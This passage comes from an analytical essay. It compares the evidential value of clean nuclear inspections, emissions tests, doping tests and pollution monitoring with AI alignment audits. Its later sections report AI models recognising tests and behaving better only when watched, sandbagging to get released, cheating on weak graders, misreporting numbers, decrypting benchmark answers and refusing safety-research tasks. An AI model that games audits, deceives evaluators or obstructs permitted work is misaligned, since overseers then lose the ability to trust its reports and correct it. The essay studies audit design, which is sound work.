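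This weakness became hard to ignore in the early 1990s, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme and found signs that North Korea's first declaration had understated its plutonium production. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to improve its checks that states' declarations were complete, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts an additional protocol must report more of its activities, including nuclear research, uranium mining and the manufacture of related equipment. It must also give inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a site, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

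Inspectors at these places can wipe surfaces with clean cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, where analysts can measure the composition of single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The results may reveal past work with nuclear material that the state never declared. The IAEA compares them with the state's reports, its own other inspections, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments.

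If three of these sources each had an independent 30% chance of revealing the hidden site, all three would miss it 34% of the time. If they found nothing and the inspection of declared material was also clean, the probability of cheating would fall to 5.2%, compared with 12.1% after a clean inspection alone. The improvement would be smaller if the same precautions hid the site from all three sources.

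When the IAEA has evaluated all this information and found no sign of diversion, undeclared production or undeclared material, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It does this only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For 2024, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. In June 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reported 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation. An additional protocol lets inspectors look for undeclared material, but states don't get the broader conclusion just by signing one.

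The broader conclusion is itself a null result, and its miss probability is much harder to calculate than a random sample's. Inspectors can count declared containers, but they have no list of hidden sites to sample from. The IAEA acknowledges that it can't provide absolute assurance. It also reduces some checks on declared material in states with the broader conclusion, so a mistake about hidden sites could also make it easier to divert material from declared ones.

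Inspectors can also lack the access they need to establish completeness. They normally examine a plant's design to work out how someone could misuse it and where to measure. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had not let them inspect one enrichment plant or see its design plans. No number of clean measurements elsewhere in Iran could make up for this lack of access.

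An AI audit has the same problem when it covers only the model versions, uses and scenarios that the developer chose to show. To look for omissions, auditors would need records of other versions and of the developer's internal use, as well as reports from users and staff. They could also examine the model's training data and use white-box methods. But internal records, staff accounts and test results may all reach the auditors through the developer, whereas the IAEA can buy satellite images without asking the state it is inspecting.

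White-box methods resemble the search for uranium particles, since both are ways to look for traces that the subject didn't choose to report. But physicists know the properties of uranium and plutonium in advance and can calibrate their instruments on known samples. Nobody has a comparable reference sample of deceptive intent, which may take a different form in each model.

### Physical traces and dispositions

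Nuclear accounting works because an operator that takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves its stock 8 kg short, even if it tries to hide the shortfall in false records or measurement errors.

A model disposed to deceive may not leave any resources unaccounted for. Auditors could check its use of computing power, network traffic and money against its authorised tasks. This might expose an agent that was secretly running other programs, but it would not expose one that gave subtly misleading advice while doing its assigned work. A model that has not yet had a reason to deceive anyone may also have no past violations to find.

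AI auditors have one great advantage over nuclear inspectors. They can copy a model, reset it and run it through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. They might tell some copies that a person will read the session records and others that nobody will. If the copies behave differently, the auditors learn something about the model's disposition. The IAEA cannot replay a year to find out what a state would have done if it had expected no inspections.

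Even so, running more copies of a model doesn't solve the sampling problem. Thousands of clean runs of one scenario are evidence only about the failure rate in that scenario. The nuclear inspectors could draw a conclusion about 100 containers from 37 because they had a list of all 100 and chose from it at random. Auditors have no such list of the situations in which a model might deceive someone.

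## How past clean inspections compared with what was later found

Most of the miss probabilities so far have been assumptions. In a few cases, evidence from outside the inspection later revealed what the inspected party had been doing, so we can estimate how often a violator would have passed.

### Iraq before 1991

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. They checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The agency shared the dates of future inspections only with the state concerned, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Iraq could therefore predict where and when inspectors would go.

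In November 1990 the inspectors correctly reported that they could account for all the material under safeguards, because Iraq still had the highly enriched uranium fuel it had declared. But Albright (1997) recounts in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraq's leaders had ordered their scientists in August to divert this fuel and build a bomb within six months, about the interval between two visits. Iraq had also spent more than $1 billion on a secret programme that tried at least five ways of enriching uranium. After the war it admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

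Iraq formally set up the enrichment programme in late 1981. At two visits a year, inspectors made about 18 routine inspections while it was running. If each inspection had an independent 10% chance of exposing the programme, the chance of all 18 missing it would have been only 15%. But the inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared, so they were almost certain to miss the programme however often they came. Their clean results were good evidence that Iraq had not yet diverted its declared fuel, but almost no evidence about anything else. The British government had other grounds for suspecting a covert programme and raised its concerns several times before the war, according to Hansard (1991).

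After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. The first team, in May 1991, still found no positive evidence of secret work, because Iraq had stripped the buildings and scattered rubble to cover the traces. But the inspectors noticed that a plant supposedly built to make transformers had an enormous electricity supply. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the team left. The next team intercepted a convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the discs, which were magnets for enriching uranium. Days later, Iraq declared the programme.

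Wider access had greatly reduced the chance that inspectors would miss something, but had not eliminated it. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents that it had hidden through four years of these inspections.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors with these broad powers left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. In between, the IAEA made routine checks of uranium under seal, but its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, warned that these were no substitute for the wider inspections. Governments had little new evidence, but they clearly remembered Iraq's past deception. In October 2002 the CIA judged in *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* that Iraq's biological weapons programme was active and that most parts of it were larger than before the 1991 war.

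The new inspections had little in common with the visits to Tuwaitha before 1991. Inspectors could choose their own sites, and Iraq now cooperated extensively, according to Kelley, who took part in the inspections of Iraq and South Africa (*Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, 2023). ElBaradei recalls in *The Age of Deception* that the IAEA followed up every intelligence lead it received and found nothing. When he told the Security Council in January 2003 that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, Western officials criticised him strongly.

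After the invasion, the American-led coalition set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. The group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

It was reasonable for officials to discount the clean results for some weapons. The IAEA itself had cautioned in the 1990s that some uncertainty was inevitable when inspectors tried to prove the absence of things that are easy to hide. Suppose an official thought there was a 90% chance of an active nuclear programme and, separately, a 90% chance of hidden biological weapons. Enrichment plants are large and leave traces, so suppose inspectors would miss a nuclear programme 20% of the time but biological weapons 70% of the time. If there were no false alarms, finding nothing should lower the official's estimate to 64% for the nuclear programme but only to 86% for biological weapons.

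To stay at 90% on both, the official would have to believe that inspectors with free access and detailed leads had no chance of finding anything. That was nearly true of the inspections before 1991, but a poor assumption about these later ones. The failed leads were also evidence against the sources that had supplied them. A discovery would have strengthened the case for war, so by conservation of expected evidence, finding nothing had to weaken it.

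Three official inquiries examined how this went wrong. The US Senate's intelligence committee found that analysts had collectively presumed Iraq had active programmes, and so played down evidence that it did not. A presidential commission found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no such weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed these two reports and Lord Butler's British one in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). He concluded that analysts had not tested alternative hypotheses and had ignored negative evidence, but he also criticised the inquiries for relying too much on hindsight.

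Officials also worried about what Iraq would do once the inspectors left. *UN Inspections in Iraq*, a report written during the inspections, quotes ElBaradei's view that they were a deterrent. If so, a clean result was evidence of how Iraq behaved under inspection, but not of what it planned to do afterwards.

### South Africa after 1991

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. It had melted down their uranium by 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force. It declared hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium without explaining what the material had been for, and the agreement did not require it to explain. Inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had kept any back.

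They began with a balance of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant only concentrates this isotope, so the amount that goes in must equal the amount in the product plus the amount left in the depleted uranium. Suppose a plant takes in 50 tonnes of natural uranium, containing 355.5 kg of uranium-235, and its operator declares 250 kg of product at 90% enrichment, containing 225 kg. The other 130.5 kg should be in the depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.26%. If the true concentration is 0.21%, about 25 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity. An error of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the depleted uranium could therefore hide the removal of enough uranium-235 for a bomb, or wrongly suggest that someone had removed it.

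The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy of this kind at each of two enrichment plants. One possible reason was that the first plant's managers saw little financial value in depleted uranium and never measured it carefully. The inspectors could still check the declaration against other records, and they found no evidence that it was incomplete. South Africa had kept operating records going back to the 1970s, although the rules required only five years' worth. These showed which parts of the plant had been running, what had gone in and come out, and, from 1980 onwards, how much electricity was used.

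In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of inspectors' recollections, one inspector describes recreating 15 years of operations with hand calculators. Laboratories in several countries dated samples of the records, partly from the ink, and agreed on the results. After examining thousands more records, the inspectors reduced the discrepancy at the plant that had made the bomb material. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the amount this plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

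To hide a bomb's worth of uranium from this audit, South Africa would have had to forge several sets of records that agreed with one another, on paper and in ink of the right age, without knowing which periods the inspectors would examine closely. Checking the records therefore made inspectors much less likely to miss hidden uranium than if they had only weighed the declared uranium.

Cooperation helped mainly by letting the inspectors choose what to see. South Africa let inspectors visit any place they asked to. Kelley reports only two agreed restrictions, which covered the country's foreign suppliers and the military systems for delivering the bombs. Iraqi staff also cooperated in May 1991, when they showed inspectors where they had buried the declared fuel, but other Iraqis were hiding the enrichment equipment at the time.

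Even so, one of the 1992 findings was true but misleading. Inspectors visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear tests there, and none had taken place. But in March 1993 South Africa's president disclosed the weapons programme, and the inspectors learned that the site had two shafts dug for nuclear tests. The 1992 report does not mention a weapons programme, although one of the inspectors later said that the country had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could account for.

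The IAEA did not draw its broader conclusion for South Africa until 2010. Neither this case nor Iraq in 2003 can be used to calculate the probability that inspectors will miss something hidden, because there was nothing to miss if the state hid nothing.

### Volkswagen on the road

American regulators certified diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed driving cycle. Manufacturers knew the cycle in advance, so Volkswagen's cheating software could recognise it. The regulators' own checks revealed no problem, and neither did the tests that manufacturers had to run on cars already in use.

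The evidence came from tests that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to run. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesels could be clean and was not looking for cheating, according to Thiruvengadam (2019). Its *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that the researchers drove three cars sold in the United States on Californian roads with portable instruments, and also tested two of them in the state regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

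Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating. One of the researchers said a difference of three to four times would not have surprised them (West Virginia University, 2017). A study of 11 major markets found that certified light-duty diesels emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit on the road (ICCT, 2017).

Suppose a regulator gives a 10% chance that a car model has cheating software. Suppose also that cars always pass in the laboratory, with or without the software. On the road, a car with the software would exceed the limit fivefold 90% of the time, and one without it 5% of the time.

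| Result | Probability of cheating software |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% |
| Passes any number of laboratory tests | 10% |
| Stays below five times the limit on the road | 1.2% |
| Exceeds five times the limit on the road | 67% |

The road test is much more informative, but there is still a one-in-three chance that a failure has an innocent explanation. The researchers submitted their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the software until September 2015.

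### Doping at two championships

Athletes know when a championship will take place and can plan their drug use around it. To estimate how many do, researchers need honest answers to an incriminating question, and the randomised-response technique makes it safer to answer honestly. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes the original version, in which each person privately rolls a die to determine whether they respond to "I have used doping substances" or to its opposite. An answer of "true" reveals little about the person because nobody else knows which statement it refers to.

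The researchers can still estimate the total. If the die picks the first statement with probability $p$ and a share $\lambda$ of people answer "true", the share who have doped is

$$\frac{\lambda-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

With $p=2/3$ and 48% answering "true", for example, the estimate is 44%.

Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, using a version of this technique. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* gives their estimates alongside the official test results, which appear in the first two rows of this table. The other rows follow if the tested athletes doped at the same rate as those surveyed and every positive result was correct.

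| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Doped in the past year (survey) | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Miss probability | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| Probability of past-year doping after a negative test | 43.3% | 55.5% |

A negative test at the World Championships thus lowered the probability that an athlete had doped in the past year by about a third of a percentage point. The drop was small partly because the survey asked about a whole year, while many drugs leave the body much sooner. The tests may have been better at detecting drugs that athletes were still using at the championships.

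Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, among others, have revisited the survey estimates (*Hidden figures*, 2022). Athletes may hide their doping even in an anonymous survey, which would make the true figures higher. But the conclusion about negative tests doesn't depend much on the exact rate. If only 10% of athletes at the World Championships had doped, the tests would still have missed 95% of them, and a negative result would have lowered the probability that an athlete had doped only from 10% to 9.5%.

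Some athletes may stay clean because they expect tests, so these figures don't show that testing is useless. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no more doping in sports that the American anti-doping agency considers high-risk than in other sports, and suggests that more frequent testing in the high-risk sports may be one reason.

### Air pollution one day in six

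The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particles in the air only once every six days and publishes the dates a year ahead. Using satellite images from 2001 to 2013, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air around 1,193 of these sites contained 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones.

Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused this gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around sites on the same schedule whose readings had no regulatory consequences. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared, mostly because pollution rose on what had been monitoring days. City governments may have helped create the gap, since they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy on monitoring days.

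A bias of 1.6% hardly matters in a county with clean air, but the monitoring was least reliable in counties near the legal limit, where a small error could change the verdict. Zou found almost no gap when a county's recent readings had been good, and a gap of more than 7% when they had approached the limit. Suppose a monitor records an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre, just below the limit of 15, and pollution is 7% higher on the other five days. The true average is then 15.3, which breaks the limit. The satellite measures haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so the gap at ground level may differ.

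Sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the cheating seems to have depended on how convenient the schedule made it.

### What made clean results informative

The table compares what a violator had to do to pass in each case.

| Inspection | What a violator had to do to pass | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Keep the work out of declared areas | Close to 100% for undeclared work |
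| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Hide everything from inspectors who chose their own sites | Unknown, but lower for a nuclear programme than before 1991 |
| South Africa | Forge years of matching records | Unknown, but probably low for large amounts |
| Volkswagen in the laboratory | Recognise a fixed driving cycle | Close to 100% |
| Championship drug tests | Stop in time or use something the tests miss | 94–99% for doping in the past year |
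| Pollution monitors | Cut pollution one day in six | High only near the limit |

Before 1991, Iraq could limit its violations to places inspectors never visited, and Volkswagen could limit its own to conditions the laboratory never reproduced. In South Africa, a violator would have had to control many kinds of evidence at once, including some it had created years before anyone planned an inspection. In the Volkswagen and pollution-monitor cases, the decisive evidence came from measuring the same thing when those being inspected did not expect a check.

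How hard an audit is for a violator to pass matters more than the violator's reputation. Iraq's reputation was equally bad in 1991 and 2003, but a clean result from inspectors who saw a quarter of one site deserved much less weight than one from inspectors who could go anywhere.

### Why famous failures mislead

The inspections of Iraq before 1991 and of Volkswagen are well known because their clean results turned out to be wrong. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 subjects, 50 of which are violating the rules, and catch 40 of the violators, missing 20%, with no false alarms. Of the 960 subjects that pass, 950 have done nothing wrong, so a clean result lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to about 1%. But if the ten misses become scandals and nobody writes about the 950 correct results, readers will conclude that clean inspections are worthless.

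Some misses are never discovered, which causes the opposite error. If only four of the ten are discovered, someone who compares those four with the 40 violators the inspectors caught will estimate the miss probability at 9% instead of 20%.

The doping survey and the pollution study avoid much of this problem because the researchers did not pick athletes or sites that had already caused a scandal. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021), Mu, Rubin and Zou later looked for another kind of cheating, in which officials switch monitors off when they expect bad air. They tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters with signs of it in 14 metropolitan areas. Someone who had read only about those 14 areas could not tell how common the practice was elsewhere.

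## Testing whether a model recognises the audit and behaves differently

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by measuring the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. An AI auditor can make a similar comparison by giving a model the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use.

Auditors can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model to tell tests from real use, counting how often it notices a test unprompted, or checking whether noticing changes its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour directly affects the probability that the audit misses a deceptive model. A model that recognises every test but acts as it would in real use is no harder to catch. But a model that recognises only one test in ten can pass the whole audit by behaving honestly in those tests, if they are the only ones that would have tempted it to deceive.

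Recognition still matters because it limits how much behaviour can differ. Suppose an ideal judge, who sees only what the model sees, can pick the test out of a pair of sessions with accuracy $a$. One way to judge would be to work out how the model would behave in each session, call the one with misbehaviour real, and guess if both or neither contain any. This method is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_{\text{use}}-p_{\text{test}})$, where the two $p$s are the model's chances of misbehaving in real use and in tests. The ideal judge does at least as well, so

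$$p_{\text{use}}-p_{\text{test}}\ \le\ 2a-1.$$

An accuracy of 62% allows a model's rate of deception to differ by up to 24 percentage points between real sessions and tests. For example, the model could deceive people in 24% of real sessions and never in a test.

Accuracy close to 50% also does not rule out that a model can recognise some real sessions. A model that is certain about 1% of real sessions and guesses about the rest will score 50.5%, and an auditor would need about 40,000 comparisons to distinguish that from pure guessing. Yet in the game with the coding assistant, a model with this ability could pass any number of tests and then misbehave in 1% of real uses.

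### A clean audit for research sabotage

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured both whether models recognised the audit and how they behaved. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company.

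The tests used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model investigates another through simulated scenarios, as in Anthropic's audit. Souly and colleagues found that Petri's sessions often looked fake, so they built new scaffolding (the instructions and tools that surround the tested model). They copied it from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after inspecting the requests that agent sends.

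The scenarios differed in four ways. The research could aim, for example, to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics. The tested model's task could involve writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. It could be studying itself or a different model, and working alone or with a user.

An AI grader flagged a small share of sessions as sabotage. People reviewed flagged sessions and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing less than the best possible work. With no confirmed cases of sabotage, the grader was hard to tune, and the study doesn't estimate how much sabotage the grader would miss.

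Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also refused many of the safety-related tasks. For instance, they objected to weakening a model's readiness to report wrongdoing and to helping train themselves without human approval. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but a session that ends in refusal gives little evidence about how the model would have done the work.

To check how realistic their scaffolding was, the researchers took logs of their own staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They then showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. Most models identified the simulated transcript less than 50% of the time, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, did so 62% of the time. The new scaffolding also improved on the original Petri, whose sabotage sessions Sonnet 4.5 picked as the more test-like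 74% of the time.

The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. All the Claude models tended to distinguish them from real transcripts, often explaining that the situations were unusually sensitive or high-stakes. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness caused by a fake-looking environment. Better scaffolding can make the environment look real, but a request to retrain a company's models looks like a test however realistic the files are.

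The clean result is considerably weaker because the models could often identify the scenarios that tested for sabotage. The near-chance scores come from ordinary coding tasks, where nobody was looking for it.

The researchers also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 generally did so less than either. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. In many of these cases, the model mentioned the possibility in passing and then treated the scenario as real.

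Petri's investigator can rewind a conversation and try again when the tested model becomes suspicious. If researchers counted only the last version, they would miss much of the suspicion that caused the rewinding, so Souly and colleagues also average over all the versions.

They describe their result as some evidence against a propensity for sabotage, but add that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or in response to a trigger they didn't try. They tested a limited set of scenarios and did not test for sabotage outside safety research. The probability that the audit misses a model may be fairly low if the model sabotages whenever it has a motive, but could be close to 1 if it waits until it is sure of escaping detection.

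### Stated and unstated awareness

Counting how often models mention being tested is easy, but it can be misleading. OpenAI did this for o3 as its capability training went on. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

How much the model reasoned about being evaluated also depended on what was at stake. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its release. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training. There was no such increase when OpenAI changed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block release. A model that seldom mentions tests when little depends on them may therefore still think about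 them when it has a reason to sandbag.

A model's stated awareness of being tested is also a poor guide to what it will do. OpenAI found that models reasoned about oversight both when they behaved well and when they behaved badly. The post *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports that, in about 32,000 runs of six models, how test-like a prompt looked predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being in a test. These are correlations, so something else about the prompts may have affected refusals.

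A fall in how often a model mentions oversight can also be ambiguous. In a test that tempted a model to falsify logs, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write its reasoning down. In separate tests, UK AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.

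White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity, can reveal some of what its written output leaves out. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator use such methods to review each audit transcript, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. cheema reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

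cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Without that, an outsider cannot tell how much less the clean results are worth. Suppose each of 100 audit sessions has a 2% chance of exposing a deceptive model. If awareness makes no difference, the miss probability is 13%, and a clean audit lowers a 20% suspicion to 3.2%. If awareness prevents all deception in 43 of the sessions and none in the other 57, the miss probability is 32% and the suspicion falls only to 7.3%.

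The true figure could be worse than that. If the 43 sessions include every one that would have given the model a good reason to deceive someone, the clean audit is no evidence against deception. This is a serious possibility because, in the study of research sabotage, the tempting scenarios were also the recognisable ones. But a model might recognise a test and become more careful about something unrelated to deception, in which case the 43% would hardly matter.

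According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside evaluation organisation METR raised the same concern about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals as "Uncertain", and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment.

### When suspicion changes behaviour

In a small experiment in November 2026, peralice used a honeypot, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. As with version 5.1, Fable and Mythos are one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so this result and the 43% figure concern the same system.

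Suppose an auditor ran ten such sessions and noticed every instance of cheating. Adding the line would raise Fable 5.2's chance of getting through all ten without cheating from 1.6% to 48%. Fable 5.1's chance would be below 0.1% with or without the line, so an auditor could have ignored the line's effect on that model.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and there are other ways to read it. The model may have suspected a test in many of the runs without the line, in which case 34% understates how often it would cheat in real use. Or the line may have worked as a reminder to behave well, without changing what the model believed about its situation. A control line that asked for good conduct and did not mention a benchmark would help to separate these explanations.

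The experiment also showed that a low cheating rate can be misleading. Fable 5.2 barely cheated in most of the honeypots in peralice's own benchmark. But in runs that a grader had flagged, peralice found that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice concluded that the model lied and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did, and had improved sharply only at avoiding recognisable honeypots.

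Some models behave worse when they suspect a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they think there will be no real consequences. Hsu and Arnesen's results for six models are consistent with this. Meta's Muse Spark said it was being tested more often than any other model the testing company Apollo Research had seen, and it recognised scenarios as honeypots. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, it still took covert actions and sandbagged so that its developer would release it.

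Recognising a test can also let a model cheat in new ways. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers. Ordinary use involves no encrypted answer key, so these cases don't establish that suspicion makes the model less honest in general.

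If a model behaves worse because it recognises a test, this mainly makes a failed audit less informative. Suppose an honest model would fail a realistic audit 5% of the time and a deceptive one would pass it 10% of the time. If both treat an unrealistic version as a game, the honest model might fail 40% of the time and the deceptive one might pass only 6% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in favour of honesty barely changes, from 9.5 to 10. But a failure multiplies the odds of deception by only about 2.4, compared with 18 in the realistic audit.

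### Making tests more realistic

If a model reacts to signs of a test, one remedy is to remove them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's investigator a library of real instructions, tool definitions and codebases so that it no longer had to invent them. They then showed another model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and recorded how often it mistook the audit for real use. That rate would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart.

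In tests that tempted a coding model to cheat, a measure of the tests' realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been reacting to the signs of a test, or the tests may still not have been realistic enough at 32.8%. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% confident about whether it is in a test or in real use. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more as realism improved, but the uncertainty was large.

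The library helped much less in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. With the library alone, the judge almost never mistook the audit for real use. Rewriting the scenario to make it more plausible raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The scenario itself was the main problem, as in the sabotage study.

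But part of that suspicion would also arise in real use. Among the real transcripts that Kissane and colleagues compared, Sonnet 4.5 judged those with harmful requests to be the least realistic. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same kinds of task occur in tests and in real use, a model will be about as suspicious in both, so its behaviour in tests will still represent its behaviour in real use. Ivanov likewise considers it acceptable for a model to suspect a test during real use, provided that it can't tell the two apart.

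A developer with records of real use can test for recognition more directly by replaying them. Kissane and colleagues did this on a small scale. They took the first message from real conversations containing harmful requests and had two Claude models write new replies. The models mentioned a possible test in only about 1% of their replies.

Replaying old conversations to a new model works best for a single message. Once the new model answers differently from the old one, the user's next message may no longer make sense, and the auditor has to simulate the rest. In agent tasks, the auditor also has to simulate the results of each action from that point on. Replays also contain only situations that have already arisen, which may not include the opportunity a deceptive model is waiting for. Ivanov has built tests for scheming and reports that they are indistinguishable from production data,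 which would help with rare situations if the result holds for other models.

### Steering a model to act as if in use

Developers could instead try to train models not to recognise tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers filtered the data for an early stage of a small training run, removing every example that mentioned a test. The model's awareness of being tested still rose during training. Penalising a model for reasoning about tests may also teach it to hide that reasoning, as happened when OpenAI penalised deceptive reasoning.

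Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers often build a steering vector by recording the model's activity as it reads text about tests and text about real use, then subtracting the test average from the real-use average. Adding this vector to the model's activity can make it act as though it were in real use.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, in a harmless way. They first trained it on documents stating that it wrote type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data in a Python program) during tests but not in real use. Other documents described a cue that always meant a test. They then trained the model to write type hints in test settings. The resulting model wrote more type hints in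 tests than in real use, and steering made it behave in tests as it would in real use.

The researchers built the vector from the original model, before adding the habit. This is an important point in the method's favour, because a real auditor would also have to work without knowing what a model does differently outside tests. Type hints are easy to count, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

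An auditor would have no such answer for a deceptive model. If the model behaves well under steering, the auditor has to consider several explanations besides honesty. The steering may have stopped the model from writing about tests without stopping it from recognising them. It may have impaired the model's planning too much for it to carry out a deception. Or the model may have believed it was in real use but still expected someone to check its work, which would deter it just as the fear of a test would.

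Auditors can rule out some of these explanations. They can check that the steered model still performs well on difficult ordinary tasks and compare it with copies steered by random vectors of the same strength. If random vectors change the behaviour as much as the chosen one, the effect probably has little to do with evaluation awareness. The same comparison helps auditors avoid false alarms, since steering might also cause bad behaviour that the model would never show in use.

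Any remaining doubt about whether the steering works belongs in the miss probability. Suppose an ordinary audit would miss 90% of deceptive models, and an audit with steering would miss 20% if the steering worked. An auditor who is certain that it works can lower a 20% suspicion of deception to 4.8% after a clean result. If there is a 40% chance that the steering has no effect on a deceptive model, the miss probability is $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.9$, or 48%, and the suspicion falls only to 10.7%.

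Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity while running its behavioural audit, its deception tests and a test of biology knowledge. Outside auditors usually can't do this because they don't have access to that activity. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside auditors need this access to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, and to run steered tests of their own.

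### Measuring the gap

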